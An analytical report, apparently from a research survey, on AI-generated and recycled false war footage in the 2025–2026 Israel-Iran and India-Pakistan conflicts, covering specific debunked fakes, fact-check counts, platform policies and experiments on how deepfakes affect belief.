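### Ruins in Tel Aviv and at Ben-Gurion airport

In June 2025 the Tehran Times posted an aerial video of a ruined city with the caption "Doomsday in Tel Aviv". Factnameh traced it to an Arabic TikTok account that regularly makes AI-generated videos of destruction. Full Fact found that the video had been online since 28 May, more than two weeks before the war, and that in one shot two cars merge into one at a junction. X users attached a Community Note, but the newspaper left the post up. Several Iranian outlets then published a compilation of Tel Aviv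 "before and after" the war, made almost entirely from AI-generated footage.

The video of a devastated Ben-Gurion airport, Israel's main international airport, also predates the war. SeeCheck's *Ben Gurion Airport Was Not Destroyed In an Iranian Attack* (2025) traces it to a YouTube channel whose description reads "AI resistance" in Arabic and which uploaded it on 12 June, the day before Israel attacked. The destruction seemed plausible because the airport closed on 13 June and Iran said it had targeted the site. In *Likely AI image of destroyed planes*, Full Fact examined a supposed image of wrecked airliners at the airport and found no credible reports of damage on that scale.

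One X user who posted the airport video insisted it was real and dared others to ask Grok. Grok replied that it was "likely fabricated". Other users kept asking, and Grok replied 312 times, according to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025). Within minutes, Grok also told users that the video probably showed real damage, Euronews (2025) reports. Asking again was therefore no use as a check, because users could keep asking until they got the answer they wanted.

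For both videos, someone only had to present an existing fantasy as news. People can also reuse AI-generated footage from one war in the next. The Algemeiner's *‘Tel Aviv Destroyed’* (2026) reproduces a post by Tal Hagin, an information warfare analyst, about an AI-generated video that users shared as new in 2026 but that had first circulated in June 2025.

### Pakistan's missiles and a nuclear promise

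In June 2025, a month after Pakistan's conflict with India, Iranian media claimed that Pakistan planned to send Iran about 750 ballistic missiles without nuclear warheads. A senior official in Pakistan's foreign ministry told the Associated Press that the reports were baseless, according to The Business Standard's *Pakistan rejects reports of missile supply to Iran*. Social media users claimed that the missiles had already been delivered and presented the AI-generated trucks with no drivers as proof.

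Missile movements can be hard to check, but 750 missiles would need a very large convoy that would have to cross a lot of open country before the missiles could threaten Israel. Israel could look for the convoy with satellites and wait for more evidence. There is no report that Israel attacked anything or changed its alert level because of the rumour.

A second rumour was that Pakistan had promised to drop a nuclear bomb on Israel if Israel dropped one on Tehran. On 15 June a popular X account quoted Mohsen Rezaei, a senior Revolutionary Guard officer and member of Iran's National Security Council, as saying so (The Week, 2025).

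Sources disagree about whether Rezaei said this. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reports that he did, on Iranian state television. Soch Fact Check found Albanian, Greek and Turkish outlets that reported the same. But another fact-checking group, iVerify Pakistan, concluded that someone had doctored the video. Daily Pakistan says in *No, Pakistan didn’t threaten Israel with Nuclear Attack* that the original interview contains no such statement and that the alteration is noticeable. The foreign reports may all depend on the same clip, so their agreement adds little evidence. Pakistani outlets had an obvious reason to want the video to be fake. A complete recording of the broadcast would be much better evidence than any of these reports.

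Within hours, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, posted that the country's nuclear weapons were for its own defence, but he did not directly address the alleged promise, according to ThePrint. Foreign Minister Ishaq Dar denied it the next day, telling the Senate, "From our side, there has been no such statement," according to Dawn's *FM Dar rubbishes ‘fake, fabricated’ video of Iranian official* (2025). He also complained about an AI-generated clip of Trump and a 2011 interview with Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, that people were sharing as new (The Express Tribune).

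In the same speech, Dar said that "Israel dare not look at Pakistan" and that the armed forces were "fully alert". He was denying that Pakistan had promised to defend Iran while warning Israel not to attack Pakistan. These positions are consistent, but a foreign reader who saw only the warning might think it confirmed the rumour.

The story's origin is also unclear. NewsGuard lists a Pakistani nuclear threat against Israel among the false claims that pro-Iran media spread. Pakistani officials blamed Indian media for a similar fake statement about a "nuclear response", according to Geo News' *'Baseless propaganda'*. Both origins are plausible, since Iran could benefit if Israel thought another country's nuclear weapons protected Tehran, and India could benefit if the world thought Pakistan was reckless.

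### The radar site in Qatar

On 28 February 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that they had "completely destroyed" the AN/FPS-132, an American early-warning radar in Qatar that tracks ballistic missiles at very long range. According to Lead Stories, the Tehran Times relayed the announcement without a picture. The newspaper also posted "before" and "after" satellite images of what it called an American radar in Qatar.

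The images actually showed the US Navy base in Manama, Bahrain. They were based on a genuine Google Earth picture, which Deutsche Welle dated to 10 February 2025. In the AI-edited "after" image, the buildings change shape and the debris repeats.

Another fake, which appeared on 3 March, showed a wrecked octagonal antenna standing on the ground, whereas the real radar has three circular antennas on a large building. Factnameh reports in *A War of Narratives Powered by AI* that accounts supporting the Iranian government shared the fake.

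But Iran did hit the radar in Qatar. Satellite images confirm damage to at least one of its three antennas on the first day of the war, according to The War Zone's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call*. An analyst who examined an image from 3 March for ABC News' *US and allied radar sites in the Middle East struck* (2026) saw debris and runoff from firefighting. In April, The Aviationist (2026) described photographs of burnt components and wiring but could not tell whether the radar could be repaired.

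Lead Stories was right that the picture of the octagonal radar was fake, and that as of 3 March neither officials nor updated satellite images had confirmed the strike. But the real radar had been damaged, so anyone who concluded from the fact-check that it was intact would have been wrong. An intelligence analyst could make the same mistake by dismissing a real attack because the most popular picture of it was fake.

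The radar matters for nuclear risk because losing early warning may leave a country less time to decide how to respond to missiles. It cost about $1.1 billion and seems to be the only one of its type in the region. Other radars and satellites overlap with it, so losing it would not leave the United States without warning. American commanders also knew what it could still detect. The fakes were more likely to mislead a government that relied on American warnings but could not see American damage reports, especially as satellite companies were delaying or withholding images.

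### The burning tower in Bahrain

A video of smoke pouring from a high-rise in Bahrain was one of the best-known fakes of the war's first weeks. *Deepfakes on the Front Lines* (2026), from FDD, a Washington think tank that campaigns for tough policies on Iran, says that Iranian government-linked networks produced most videos of this kind and that Russian and Chinese media and accounts spread them. The Washington Examiner's *Iran's AI disinformation campaign* reports that Iranian state media and officials shared AI-generated footage of a burning skyscraper on 2 March, apparently the Bahrain video.

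People in Bahrain had good reason to believe that a building was on fire. A real video, which ABC News reviewed, shows an apparent drone hitting a radar dome at the navy base in Manama on the first day of the war. In Dubai, a video of a rocket hitting the Burj Khalifa was AI-generated, but Iran did hit a terminal at the city's airport, and genuine videos showed smoke near the tower (Eurovision News Spotlight). Some influencers there deleted posts because they weren't sure what the country's strict rules allowed, which left fewer genuine posts to compare with the fakes.

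Iranian missiles did target Qatar's gas facilities, but an account using the stolen name and logo of MizarVision, a Chinese satellite intelligence company, posted a false image of the Ras Laffan refinery in flames. Deutsche Welle found that the plumes of smoke were nearly identical because someone had copied and pasted them.

### Who made the fakes and what they gained

The Associated Press reported in March 2026 that state actors were behind much of the visual misinformation about the war. It is easier to show that states spread this material than that they made it. The Tehran Times posted false images on its own accounts, as did the Iranian embassy in Austria, which published an AI-generated picture of a bloodstained schoolbag. But the "Doomsday" video came from a TikTok account that regularly makes such fantasies, and there is no public evidence that the government commissioned it. A state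 that wants false footage can often use what is already online.

Cyabra, a company that tracks influence campaigns, reported that it had found Iran was behind the deepfake effort. Daniel Byman, a scholar of terrorism and international security, cites the report in his Foreign Policy article *Deepfakes are Already Shaping Opinions Around Conflicts* (2026). He thinks Iran wanted to look as if it was winning, or at least hurting its enemies, so that it could outlast them.

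The first audience for the false footage was the Iranian public. Iran's economy was collapsing before the war, and the government had shot thousands of peaceful protesters. A military humiliation would have weakened the government further, and false pictures of a burning Tel Aviv helped to hide one. Officials' written claims served the same purpose. According to Factnameh, Ali Larijani, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, claimed that more than 500 American troops had died when the US military had confirmed six deaths.

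Iran also wanted foreign publics to think that it was fighting back effectively against an unjust war, so that their governments would press Washington to stop. And it wanted to weaken American and Israeli morale. Most Americans already opposed the war, and CSIS's *How to Lose an Information War in 10 Days* describes deepfakes of US soldiers regretting a conflict they had not chosen, alongside posts about the price of petrol.

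Marc Owen Jones, who studies disinformation at Northwestern University in Qatar, told Ward in *How misinformation and AI deepfakes on social media* that many AI-generated images exaggerated Iran's successes, arguably to get Gulf governments to push for de-escalation. An image of a burning tower in Manama suggests to Bahrainis that hosting an American base is dangerous. But it could also make them angry enough to want Iran punished, so images meant to shorten the war might have prolonged it.

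False footage was less useful for deterring Israel and the United States. Israel's air force knows how many F-35s it has, so a picture of a crashed one won't make its pilots more cautious. Such pictures are more likely to impress other countries. Russian and Chinese state media shared the picture of the captured pilot, and both countries sell fighters that compete with American ones. China had already used fake images of downed French Rafale jets in May 2025 to promote its own J-35, according to a US congressional commission that Byman cites.

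Iran's enemies used misleading footage too. In June 2025 Israel's foreign minister shared a video that appeared to show a clean, precise strike on Tehran's Evin prison. The real attack killed prisoners, visiting relatives and passers-by, according to *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World* (Alimardani and Gregory, 2025). In 2026 Netanyahu's account posted a video in which he urged Iranians, in AI-generated Farsi, to take to the streets. Anonymous accounts shared AI-generated videos of Revolutionary Guards fleeing with their families. Iranians who believed these videos could have thought an uprising was less risky than it was.

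Many of the people who posted false war footage only wanted money. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said that a man in Pakistan had posted AI-generated war videos from 31 hacked accounts. He had renamed the accounts "Iran War Monitor" or similar on 27 February, the day before the war began. People paid by the view have no reason to care whether a video helps Iran or Israel, or whether it frightens a government.

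### Whether anyone acted on the footage

No public account of either war documents a strike, a military alert or a threat made in response to false footage. Trump phoned his generals to check the video of a burning aircraft carrier and learned that it was false. Dar warned Israel in the same speech in which he denied the nuclear rumour, but Israel's bombing of Iran, Pakistan's neighbour, was reason enough for a warning. Byman says only that deepfakes "possibly" mislead government officials.

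The clearest official response was to a video that people wrongly thought was fake. On 13 March 2026 Netanyahu's office released a poor-quality video of him, and some users thought they saw six fingers on one hand, a common sign of AI-generated video. Rumours spread that he was dead and that the video was a cover-up. He then released several more videos to show that he was alive, but speculation continued, according to Ward. Such a rumour would be a serious problem in a nuclear crisis, because a government that thinks an enemy leader is dead may not know who controls that country's weapons or whose assurances it can trust.

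Most of the fakes appeared after the decisions to start both wars, so they can't have caused those decisions. When Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, Factnameh expected to see the usual old pictures recirculated. It found none at first, because Iranians were posting so much real footage, and large numbers of AI-generated videos appeared only after Iran retaliated. Eurovision News Spotlight reports that the surge of fakes in 2026 also followed the first American and Israeli strikes.

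Leaders kept making decisions after the fakes had spread. The United States entered the first war eight days after it began, and by then Iranian television had widely broadcast false images of F-35s. In June 2026 an AI-generated video of Iranian soldiers firing a rocket at an American helicopter circulated during renewed fighting in which US forces struck Iranian radar and air-defence sites (The Express Tribune). The timing alone doesn't rule out that the fakes affected leaders' decisions in these cases. The better argument against an effect is that the American military could easily find out whether its own helicopters were under attack.

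These wars also provide limited evidence about nuclear risk. Iran had no nuclear weapons to use, however badly it misread events, and the fakes its enemies saw were mostly about their own forces.

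## Counts of false posts, their reach and the share made with AI

Nobody has counted all the false footage from any of these wars. Researchers have counted samples, such as posts on X, clips that fact-checkers debunked and corrections that X users wrote. In two counts from 2025, old or relabelled footage was about four or five times as common as AI-generated footage. AI's share seems to have grown since then. It doubled between June 2025 and March 2026 among all the falsehoods that a network of European fact-checkers examined.

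### India and Pakistan, May 2025

The Center for the Study of Organized Hate examined 437 posts on X about the conflict. Verified accounts published 179 of them (41%), and only 73 (17%) carried a Community Note. The centre found that much of the false material was old or unrelated footage, and that edited video game clips got millions of views.

BOOM's *Recycled Footage And AI Fueled Operation Sindoor Disinfo* (2025) reports that 64.4% of the 101 fact-checks the site published in May 2025, in English, Hindi and Bangla, concerned old or unrelated material. Only 69 of the 101 were about the conflict. The share among those 69 could be anywhere from 48% (33 checks), if all 32 of the other checks concerned such material, to 94% (65 checks), if none did.

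Thirteen of BOOM's checks involved AI: seven videos, three images and three deepfakes. Even if all 13 were about the conflict, they would make up only 19% of the conflict checks.

### The war of June 2025

The most detailed count covers the 12-day war between Israel and Iran. For *Ballistic Fakes* (2025), Yasur, Ram and Ring of the non-profit Israel Internet Association searched a Google database of fact-checks for "Israel" or "Iran" in 17 languages. They kept 534 checks from 13 to 24 June and had an outside coder classify each one. They separately analysed 58 checks from two Israeli groups.

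Of the 534 checks, 76% concerned footage or claims with the wrong date, 63% concerned footage or claims with the wrong place, and 20% concerned AI-generated content. The figures total more than 100% because one item can be false in several ways. For example, an AI-generated video from an earlier crisis could also have the wrong date.

AI was much more common in still images (41%) than in videos (17%), but 84% of the checks were about videos, so most of the AI fakes were videos. Ring points out that AI had become the leading tool for fabricating or altering material, ahead of older editing techniques. This is compatible with the 20% figure because most people who spread false footage changed only the caption.

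The study also gives a rough idea of how common the more dangerous claims are. Damage to buildings and infrastructure appeared in 44% of the checks and explosions in 39%. Displays of military power, including trucks supposedly carrying missiles to be launched at Israel, appeared in 15%, so reports of forces on the move, which are harder to check, were a small minority here. Some users claimed that Iran or Israel had carried out a nuclear attack, but the study doesn't give a count of these claims.

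The Jerusalem Post reported that about 72% of the false content served Iran's side and 24% served Israel's, and that 90% of the AI-generated items served Iran's. According to Iran International's *Disinformation during June war favored Tehran, Israeli think tank says* (2025), the researchers coded each item by which party they judged could benefit from it. The 72% is therefore not an estimate of how much the Iranian government produced. A video of Tel Aviv in ruins would count as serving Iran even if a student in Brazil had made it to earn money from views.

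All of these percentages depend on what fact-checkers chose to check. Misbar, a Jordanian organisation, did a quarter of the 534 checks, and Indian groups did another quarter. The database includes only organisations that add a special tag to their pages. The sample counts checks rather than clips, so a video that ten organisations debunked could count ten times, which probably gives extra weight to the most popular fakes. An old clip is also easier to debunk than a good AI-generated one, which could make AI's share look too small. Yasur and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine all the false content from the war, but they assume that the checks are representative of it, which nobody has tested.

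### The war of 2026

In March 2026, 34 organisations responding to EDMO's monthly member questionnaire reported 1,690 fact-checks, of which 665 were about the war with Iran, according to EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026). Across all topics, including elections, 338 checks (20%) were of AI-generated or AI-altered content. Even if all 338 had been about the war, 327 of the war checks (49%) would not have involved AI.

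Thompson (2026), in *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online*, reported that The New York Times had identified more than 110 different AI-generated images and videos from the first two weeks of the war. AI's share can't be calculated from this figure because the newspaper gave no matching count of old clips. The number of posts must also have been far higher than 110, since BBC Verify found the same AI-generated video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv in more than 300 posts.

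Brookings analyzed the Community Notes that X users write, including the many that never appear in public. More than 5,000 notes had mentioned AI since the war began. Such notes made up 1.5% of all notes around the 2024 US election and 7 to 8% in the two months before the analysis. The search terms included "bot" and "Claude", so the count would include notes that called an account a bot. It would also include notes that wrongly called a real video AI-generated. Brookings cautions that a note mentioning AI does not prove that anyone used it.

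Counts for this war differ enormously. Jewish News' *AI fakes and recycled war footage flood social media amid Iran conflict* reports that Full Fact had identified at least 20 widely shared false or misleading items early on, and warned that they were only a fraction of what was circulating. Cyabra's *The AI Propaganda War* (2026) reports more than 37,000 pieces of AI-generated or manipulated content in the first week. Cyabra is a company with a commercial interest in large numbers.

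| Source | Sample | Main figures |
|---|---|---|
| Center for the Study of Organized Hate | 437 posts on X about India and Pakistan, May 2025 | 41% from verified accounts; 17% with a Community Note |
| BOOM | 101 fact-checks on all topics, May 2025 | 64.4% old or unrelated material; 13% AI |
| Yasur and colleagues | 534 fact-checks on the Israel-Iran war, June 2025 | 76% wrong date; 63% wrong place; 20% AI |
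| EDMO | 1,502 fact-checks on all topics, June 2025 | 10% AI |
| EDMO | 1,690 fact-checks on all topics, March 2026 | 20% AI |
| Brookings | Community Notes on all topics, 2024 and 2026 | Share mentioning AI rose from 1.5% to 7–8% |
| Thompson | AI-generated items about the war, first two weeks, 2026 | More than 110 items; millions of views |
| BBC Verify | AI-generated videos and satellite images of the war, March 2026 | Hundreds of millions of views |
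| Cyabra (company figures) | Pro-Iran campaign, first week of the war, 2026 | More than 37,000 items; more than 145 million views |

### Whether AI's share rose

The table's two figures of 20%, from June 2025 and March 2026, cannot be compared directly, because Yasur and colleagues looked only at fact-checks about a war, while EDMO's figure for 2026 covers every topic.

The fairest comparison is between EDMO's figures for June 2025 and March 2026, because the method was the same and 27 of the 31 organisations that took part in June 2025 also took part in March 2026. EDMO's *Israel-Iran War* (2025) reports that 147 of 1,502 fact-checks in June 2025, or 10%, involved AI. That share had doubled by March 2026, which is far too large a change to be due to chance.

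The war with Iran can't explain all of that increase, because AI's share had already reached 20% in January 2026, before the war began, and was about 17% in February. Brookings likewise found that AI-related notes had been increasing for two months, with surges after a terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in Australia and after violence linked to immigration enforcement in Minnesota.

AI-generated material probably became more common in war footage too, given the general trend and the cheaper tools, but nobody has published the same war-only count for both years. The starting point was already high, as AI-generated videos of the June 2025 war were the most widely circulated false story among EDMO's members that month. EDMO suggests that this was partly because real footage was scarce after Israel asked people not to share pictures of the areas that Iran had hit. If that's right, AI's share depends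 on the supply of real footage as well as on the technology, and it could fall in a war that thousands of people are free to film.

Changes in fact-checkers' attention can also be mistaken for changes in the fakes. EDMO's members published 147 checks about Ukraine in June 2025 and 81 in March 2026, although the war was still going on. There may have been fewer false claims about Ukraine, or the fact-checkers may have been too busy with Iran to look for them. Part of the rise in AI-related checks could similarly be due to fact-checkers taking more interest in AI.

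Old footage still circulated during the 2026 war. Chopra (2026), in *'Narrative war'*, reported that AFP's fact-checkers were debunking old videos from pro-Iranian accounts in the first days of the war, and that people were still passing off game footage as missile strikes. Both kinds will probably appear in the next crisis.

### What view counts measure

BBC Verify's total of hundreds of millions of views is the largest in the table, but it covers "numerous" examples with no published list. The New York Times said only that its 110 items drew millions of views. The two figures are compatible, since "millions" could mean almost any large number. Neither is a good estimate of how many people saw the fakes, because one person can account for several views and some views come from automated accounts. People can also watch a clip without believing it.

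The company figures need even more caution. In Cyabra's *How Iran Used AI to Fight a War Online*, the 37,000 items are posts that fake accounts "generated and amplified", which together had about 18 million potential views. Cyabra credits the whole campaign with 145 million views. It's unclear where the rest came from or how many of the posts contained AI-generated footage.

Cyabra also reports that 47 fake accounts got more than 40 million views with videos of military funerals, suffering American soldiers and grieving children. It describes them as part of an Iran-aligned operation, citing identical dialogue and synchronised posting. PolitiFact found at least 11 TikTok, Facebook and YouTube accounts with similar fake videos of service members, which had 29.6 million views. It stresses a financial motive, since creators can earn money from viral videos or use them to send viewers to websites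 that sell things or steal personal information. Identical dialogue and synchronised posting would fit either explanation, because someone running many accounts for profit would also reuse a successful video.

All these totals leave out most private messages. Thompson writes that people saw the fakes "countless more times" in messaging apps popular in the region. Researchers can't search those apps the way they can search X, so a clip that spread mainly through family and neighbourhood groups might never appear in a dataset.

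These data also don't measure what leaders saw. A clip with 20 million views may never reach a minister, and even one with few views could matter a great deal if a defence minister saw it.

### How false posts spread

X includes its verified mark in the paid Premium subscription, so the mark does not show that an account's owner is a reliable source on a war. Verified accounts published 41% of the posts that the Center for the Study of Organized Hate examined. This shows that verification did not keep falsehoods out, but not that it helped them spread. Showing that would require knowing what share of accurate posts about the conflict also came from verified accounts.

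Subscribers can also earn money. Graham, the digital media researcher, told BBC Verify that X's revenue-sharing scheme requires a Premium subscription and five million impressions in three months. He estimates that it pays $8 to $12 per million impressions from verified users, though X does not publish its rates. At those rates, an account with the minimum five million impressions would earn at most $60, and a clip with 100 million would earn at most $1,200. These sums are small, although Graham calls viral AI content "basically a money printer". The business makes sense mainly because the clips cost almost nothing to make and one person can run dozens of accounts, like the man in Pakistan with 31 hacked ones.

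Ranking algorithms determine how many people see a post beyond the account's own followers. Cyabra attributes 72% of the views of the campaign it studied to TikTok and thinks the app's short videos and recommendations made it especially effective. It also describes an account that published seven similar videos within a minute, after which fake accounts filled the posts with comments to push them up the rankings. Outside researchers can't measure how much difference those comments made because they can't rerun TikTok's algorithm without them. TikTok's share may also be large partly because platforms count views differently.

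Television can then bring the footage to people who don't use social media. BOOM found that Aaj Tak, Business Today and ABP News had aired an October 2023 video of strikes on Gaza as footage of India's attack on Pakistan. A month later, Indian channels also mislabelled footage during the Iran-Israel conflict, according to BOOM's *Iran-Israel Conflict Drives Misinformation Surge In June 2025*. Zee News showed a restaurant fire in Tajikistan as an Iranian strike on an Israeli ministry. In both wars with Iran, major Israeli broadcasters aired unverified footage from social media, including old videos, AI-generated content and a clip from a flight simulator, according to IWPR, an organisation that trains and supports journalists in conflict zones.

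Newspapers can also get false pictures from their usual suppliers, even if they take nothing from social media. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral* reports that in 2026 Der Spiegel removed several images, very likely AI-generated, from its coverage of Iran. The images had come from an agency called SalamPix and entered German picture databases through a French agency.

The view counts for posts don't include the audiences of these broadcasts and articles. Those audiences matter because a minister who never opens X may well watch the evening news, and a clip looks more credible after a national broadcaster has chosen to show it.

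### Community Notes and X's payment rule

X relies largely on its users to correct false posts. A volunteer writes a note, and other volunteers rate it. The note appears under the post only if enough raters who usually disagree find it helpful. This rule makes it harder for one political camp to take over the system, but the system may work poorly in a conflict between two countries, when raters on each side want to believe their own government.

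The system is also slow to expand in a crisis. A company can move its own moderators to an urgent subject, but Brookings points out that X can't control how many volunteers turn up on a given day. The share of notes that volunteers rated helpful has fallen over time. Meta has adopted a similar system on Facebook, Instagram and Threads while cutting back its support for fact-checking, so the same weakness now affects more platforms.

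X's March 2026 rule on unlabelled AI war videos suspends creators who break it from revenue sharing for 90 days, and repeat offenders permanently, according to Particle News' *AI War Fakes Flood Social Platforms During Iran Conflict*. The rule is aimed at people like the owner of the 31 accounts. X's head of product said that "99%" of the accounts spreading such videos were trying to make money from revenue sharing, but X has not published evidence for that figure.

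A rule like this would have covered only a small part of the false footage in the June 2025 war. Yasur and colleagues found that AI had generated 17% of the false videos that fact-checkers examined, so the rule would not have applied to at least 83% of them. The rule also seems to leave out still images, such as the Tehran Times' fake satellite pictures.

The penalty doesn't affect accounts that earn no money from X, which probably include those of embassies and state media. Creators who do earn money can avoid it by labelling a video as AI-generated, and other users can then repost the video without the label. The penalty is also hard to enforce. Brookings notes that X relies on file metadata, which people can remove, and on Community Notes that volunteers have rated helpful, which are rare.

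The rule also applies only to X. BBC Verify asked TikTok and Meta whether they planned anything similar, and neither company replied.

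## Experiments with the public and with military planners

Experiments can test whether people believe what they see, which view counts can't measure. Most experiments so far have used footage of politicians' speeches rather than missiles, and most participants have been ordinary adults answering online surveys.

### What viewers believe

Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, compared three kinds of false video that supported the same claim. In spring 2023 they showed 802 Austrian adults a Facebook post with a video of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Some saw a real clip from an interview about Christian values in Europe, with an accurate caption. Others saw the same clip with a caption claiming that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine. Others saw a crudely edited version, in which the researchers had spliced in her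 voice from other interviews so that she seemed to single out Christian refugees. Others saw a deepfake, in which a voice imitator spoke the false words and a phone app matched von der Leyen's lips to them.

The table compares each false version with the real video. Effects are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| Version | Credibility | Agreement with the false claim (1 to 7) | Effect on agreement |
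|---|---|---|---|
| Real video, true caption | | 3.47 | |
| Real video, false caption | 0.26 lower (could be chance) | 3.87 | 0.23 higher (could be chance) |
| Crude edit | 0.31 lower | 4.25 | 0.44 higher |
| Deepfake | 0.63 lower | 4.01 | 0.30 higher |

Viewers trusted the deepfake least, but it still changed what they thought von der Leyen believed. The crude edit misled them most, although the difference between it and the deepfake could be due to chance. Only the deepfake clearly lowered their opinion of her integrity.

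How much people trusted a video did not explain how far it misled them. Weikmann and colleagues suggest that hearing and seeing someone say the words leaves a memory that outweighs the viewer's doubts, but they did not test this. They measured the false belief with a single question in the same short survey, so some participants may just have been repeating what they had heard. Seeing a fake did not increase support for three other false statements, which were about the EU and its politicians in general.

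The result for the false caption may understate the danger of old war footage. Anyone who listened to the interview could notice that von der Leyen never said what the caption claimed. A clip of an explosion has no speech to check against the caption, so viewers could mistake a plane crash in Philadelphia for an attack on Karachi.

Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, showed 982 American adults false news articles as text alone, with AI-generated still images, or with real videos taken out of context. People found an article about an invented deal between Putin and Zelensky to end the war in Ukraine more credible with the video than as text alone. The format made no difference for an article claiming that a missile had hit flight MH370, the Malaysian airliner that disappeared in 2014.

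Both experiments date from 2023, and AI-generated video has improved a lot since then. TechRadar's *Most people now can't separate AI videos from reality* reports a 2026 test in which more than 1,000 people correctly identified clips as real or AI-generated 57.1% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Runway, which ran the test, sells the video generator involved, so it benefits from a low score. But if the result is roughly right, viewers can no longer rely on the odd voices and stiff faces that made people distrust earlier deepfakes.

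People who overestimate their ability to spot fakes may also spread more of them. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) used 21 pairs of AI-generated and human-made videos and found that overconfidence in telling them apart correlated with the intention to share. Overconfidence may not be the cause, and the videos were about health, the environment and entertainment rather than war.

### Video compared with text

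In a survey experiment on foreign policy, *Let's Get Reel* (2026) compared the effects of video and text on emotions and policy preferences. Participants learned about a scenario from an AI-generated video, a long text with AI-generated images, a plain long text or a short text. The video's effects were statistically indistinguishable from those of the plain long text and slightly weaker than those of the text with images. The researchers had expected the video to arouse the strongest emotions and change policy preferences the most. Many warnings about false footage rest on a similar assumption, that video inflames people more than words do.

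Hameleers and van der Meer also found that people's emotional responses to their false articles did not depend on the format. Together, these results are good evidence against the idea that video is uniquely inflammatory. The amount of detail people get seems to matter more, since all three of the longer formats in *Let's Get Reel* had more effect than the short text.

That last comparison is less reassuring than it looks. Someone scrolling through a phone during a crisis rarely chooses between a video and a long article. The usual alternative to a video of a burning city is a one-line post saying that the city is burning, and in the experiment the video had a stronger effect than the short text. Video could also do more harm than text simply because more people watch and share it. An experiment that assigns everyone something to watch or read can't measure that. The video in *Let's Get Reel*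 presented a scenario to survey participants, who had no reason to think that they were watching breaking news.

### How long the damage lasts

Corrections can change what people believe about a video without undoing its other effects. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment by Hameleers and colleagues with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Some Americans saw a deepfake of Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, sympathising with the rioters who broke into the US Capitol. Some Dutch participants saw one of Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme anti-immigrant speech.

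Participants found the deepfakes much less believable than genuine videos but still thought less of the politicians afterwards. A fact-check shown immediately after the video made people even less likely to believe it, but did not improve their opinion of the politicians. Some participants read general tips on spotting false news beforehand, but these had almost no effect. The damage to the politicians' reputations had mostly faded by the end of the week, although seeing the video twice made it worse among the Americans.

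India waited about two weeks before striking Pakistan in both 2019 and 2025, so the effect of a single clip from the first day might have worn off by then. But new clips appeared throughout both crises, and once the fighting began in May 2025, each government had only hours between decisions.

Effects on a politician's reputation may also be a poor guide to how fake footage changes feelings about an enemy. The damage was worst among people who had liked the politician, while those who already disliked Pelosi or Buma hardly changed their ratings because their ratings were already low. Most people in a country at war probably have a low opinion of the enemy's government too. Fake footage of an atrocity might barely change that opinion but still make them more impatient for revenge, which the experiment did not measure.

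The effect of a correction can also wear off. *Correcting campaign misinformation* (2024) tested a fact-check on 1,841 people in Britain who had read a claim that immigration from the EU harms the National Health Service. The fact-check corrected their beliefs at first, but the effect had disappeared by the follow-up survey. The supposed source of the correction, whether an independent organisation, a left-wing newspaper or a right-wing one, made little difference. The finding about sources is mildly encouraging for governments that want to calm their own public, but all three sources were British, and people would probably find a correction from the enemy much harder to accept.

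### Doubt about genuine footage

Teaching people to distrust fakes can also make them distrust real evidence. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation in three experiments with a total of 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. These measures reduced false beliefs but increased scepticism.

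Politicians can take advantage of this scepticism. The Cipher Brief's *When Deepfakes Become Doctrine* cites experiments, published in the American Political Science Review in 2025, in which politicians gained support by falsely dismissing scandals as misinformation. *The Liar's Dividend*, the paper by Schiff, Schiff and Bueno that reports those experiments, found that the tactic worked against scandals reported in text but was largely ineffective against video.

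Even video may not settle the matter during a war. Early in Sudan's civil war, supporters of the army spread a rumour that the leader of the rival Rapid Support Forces, known as Hemedti, was dead and that any new footage of him was fake. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports a survey in which only 52.6% of the 378 people who had since seen a video of him believed it was real. The rest distrusted it or weren't sure, although deepfake detection had not supported the rumour. This was a survey rather than an experiment, so the people who doubted the video may have been those who most wanted Hemedti dead. Still, a leader who appeared on video to call off an attack could meet similar doubts.

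### Support for retaliation

No published experiment seems to have shown people false footage of an attack and then measured their support for retaliation. This is a serious gap because public anger is one of the main ways false footage could push a well-informed leader to escalate. *The visual nature of information warfare* asserts that misleading war videos eventually influence support for armed intervention, which is plausible but needs testing.

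The closest evidence comes from surveys about an attack described in text. The *Appendix to Denying the Obvious* reports three experiments in which Americans read that someone had sunk two US oil tankers in the Persian Gulf. Some participants read that the suspected country had claimed responsibility, and others that it had denied involvement. They rated four American responses: public condemnation, sanctions, air strikes on a military base, and war with an invasion. The researchers combined the ratings into a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more support for escalation.

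In the first experiment, with 954 people, the only evidence against Iran was that independent observers thought the attacking ships looked Iranian. An Iranian denial lowered support for escalation by about 14 points. In the second, with 477 other people, the accused country was Qatar instead of Iran, and a denial lowered support by about 20 points. In the third, 492 people read that sailors, satellite images, foreign intelligence and journalists all pointed to Iran. A denial lowered support by only about 3 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

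A country blamed for an attack because of false footage would presumably deny it. That true denial might calm the other side's public if people thought the footage was weak evidence, but it might do almost nothing if they found the footage as convincing as satellite images. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, because none of the three experiments used video. Researchers could find out cheaply by repeating the tanker survey, showing half the participants a false clip of the attack, and correcting it for some of them before asking about air strikes.

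Even then, a survey would measure the answers people give, and a leader would still have to judge whether they would vote or protest accordingly.

### The NATO exercise

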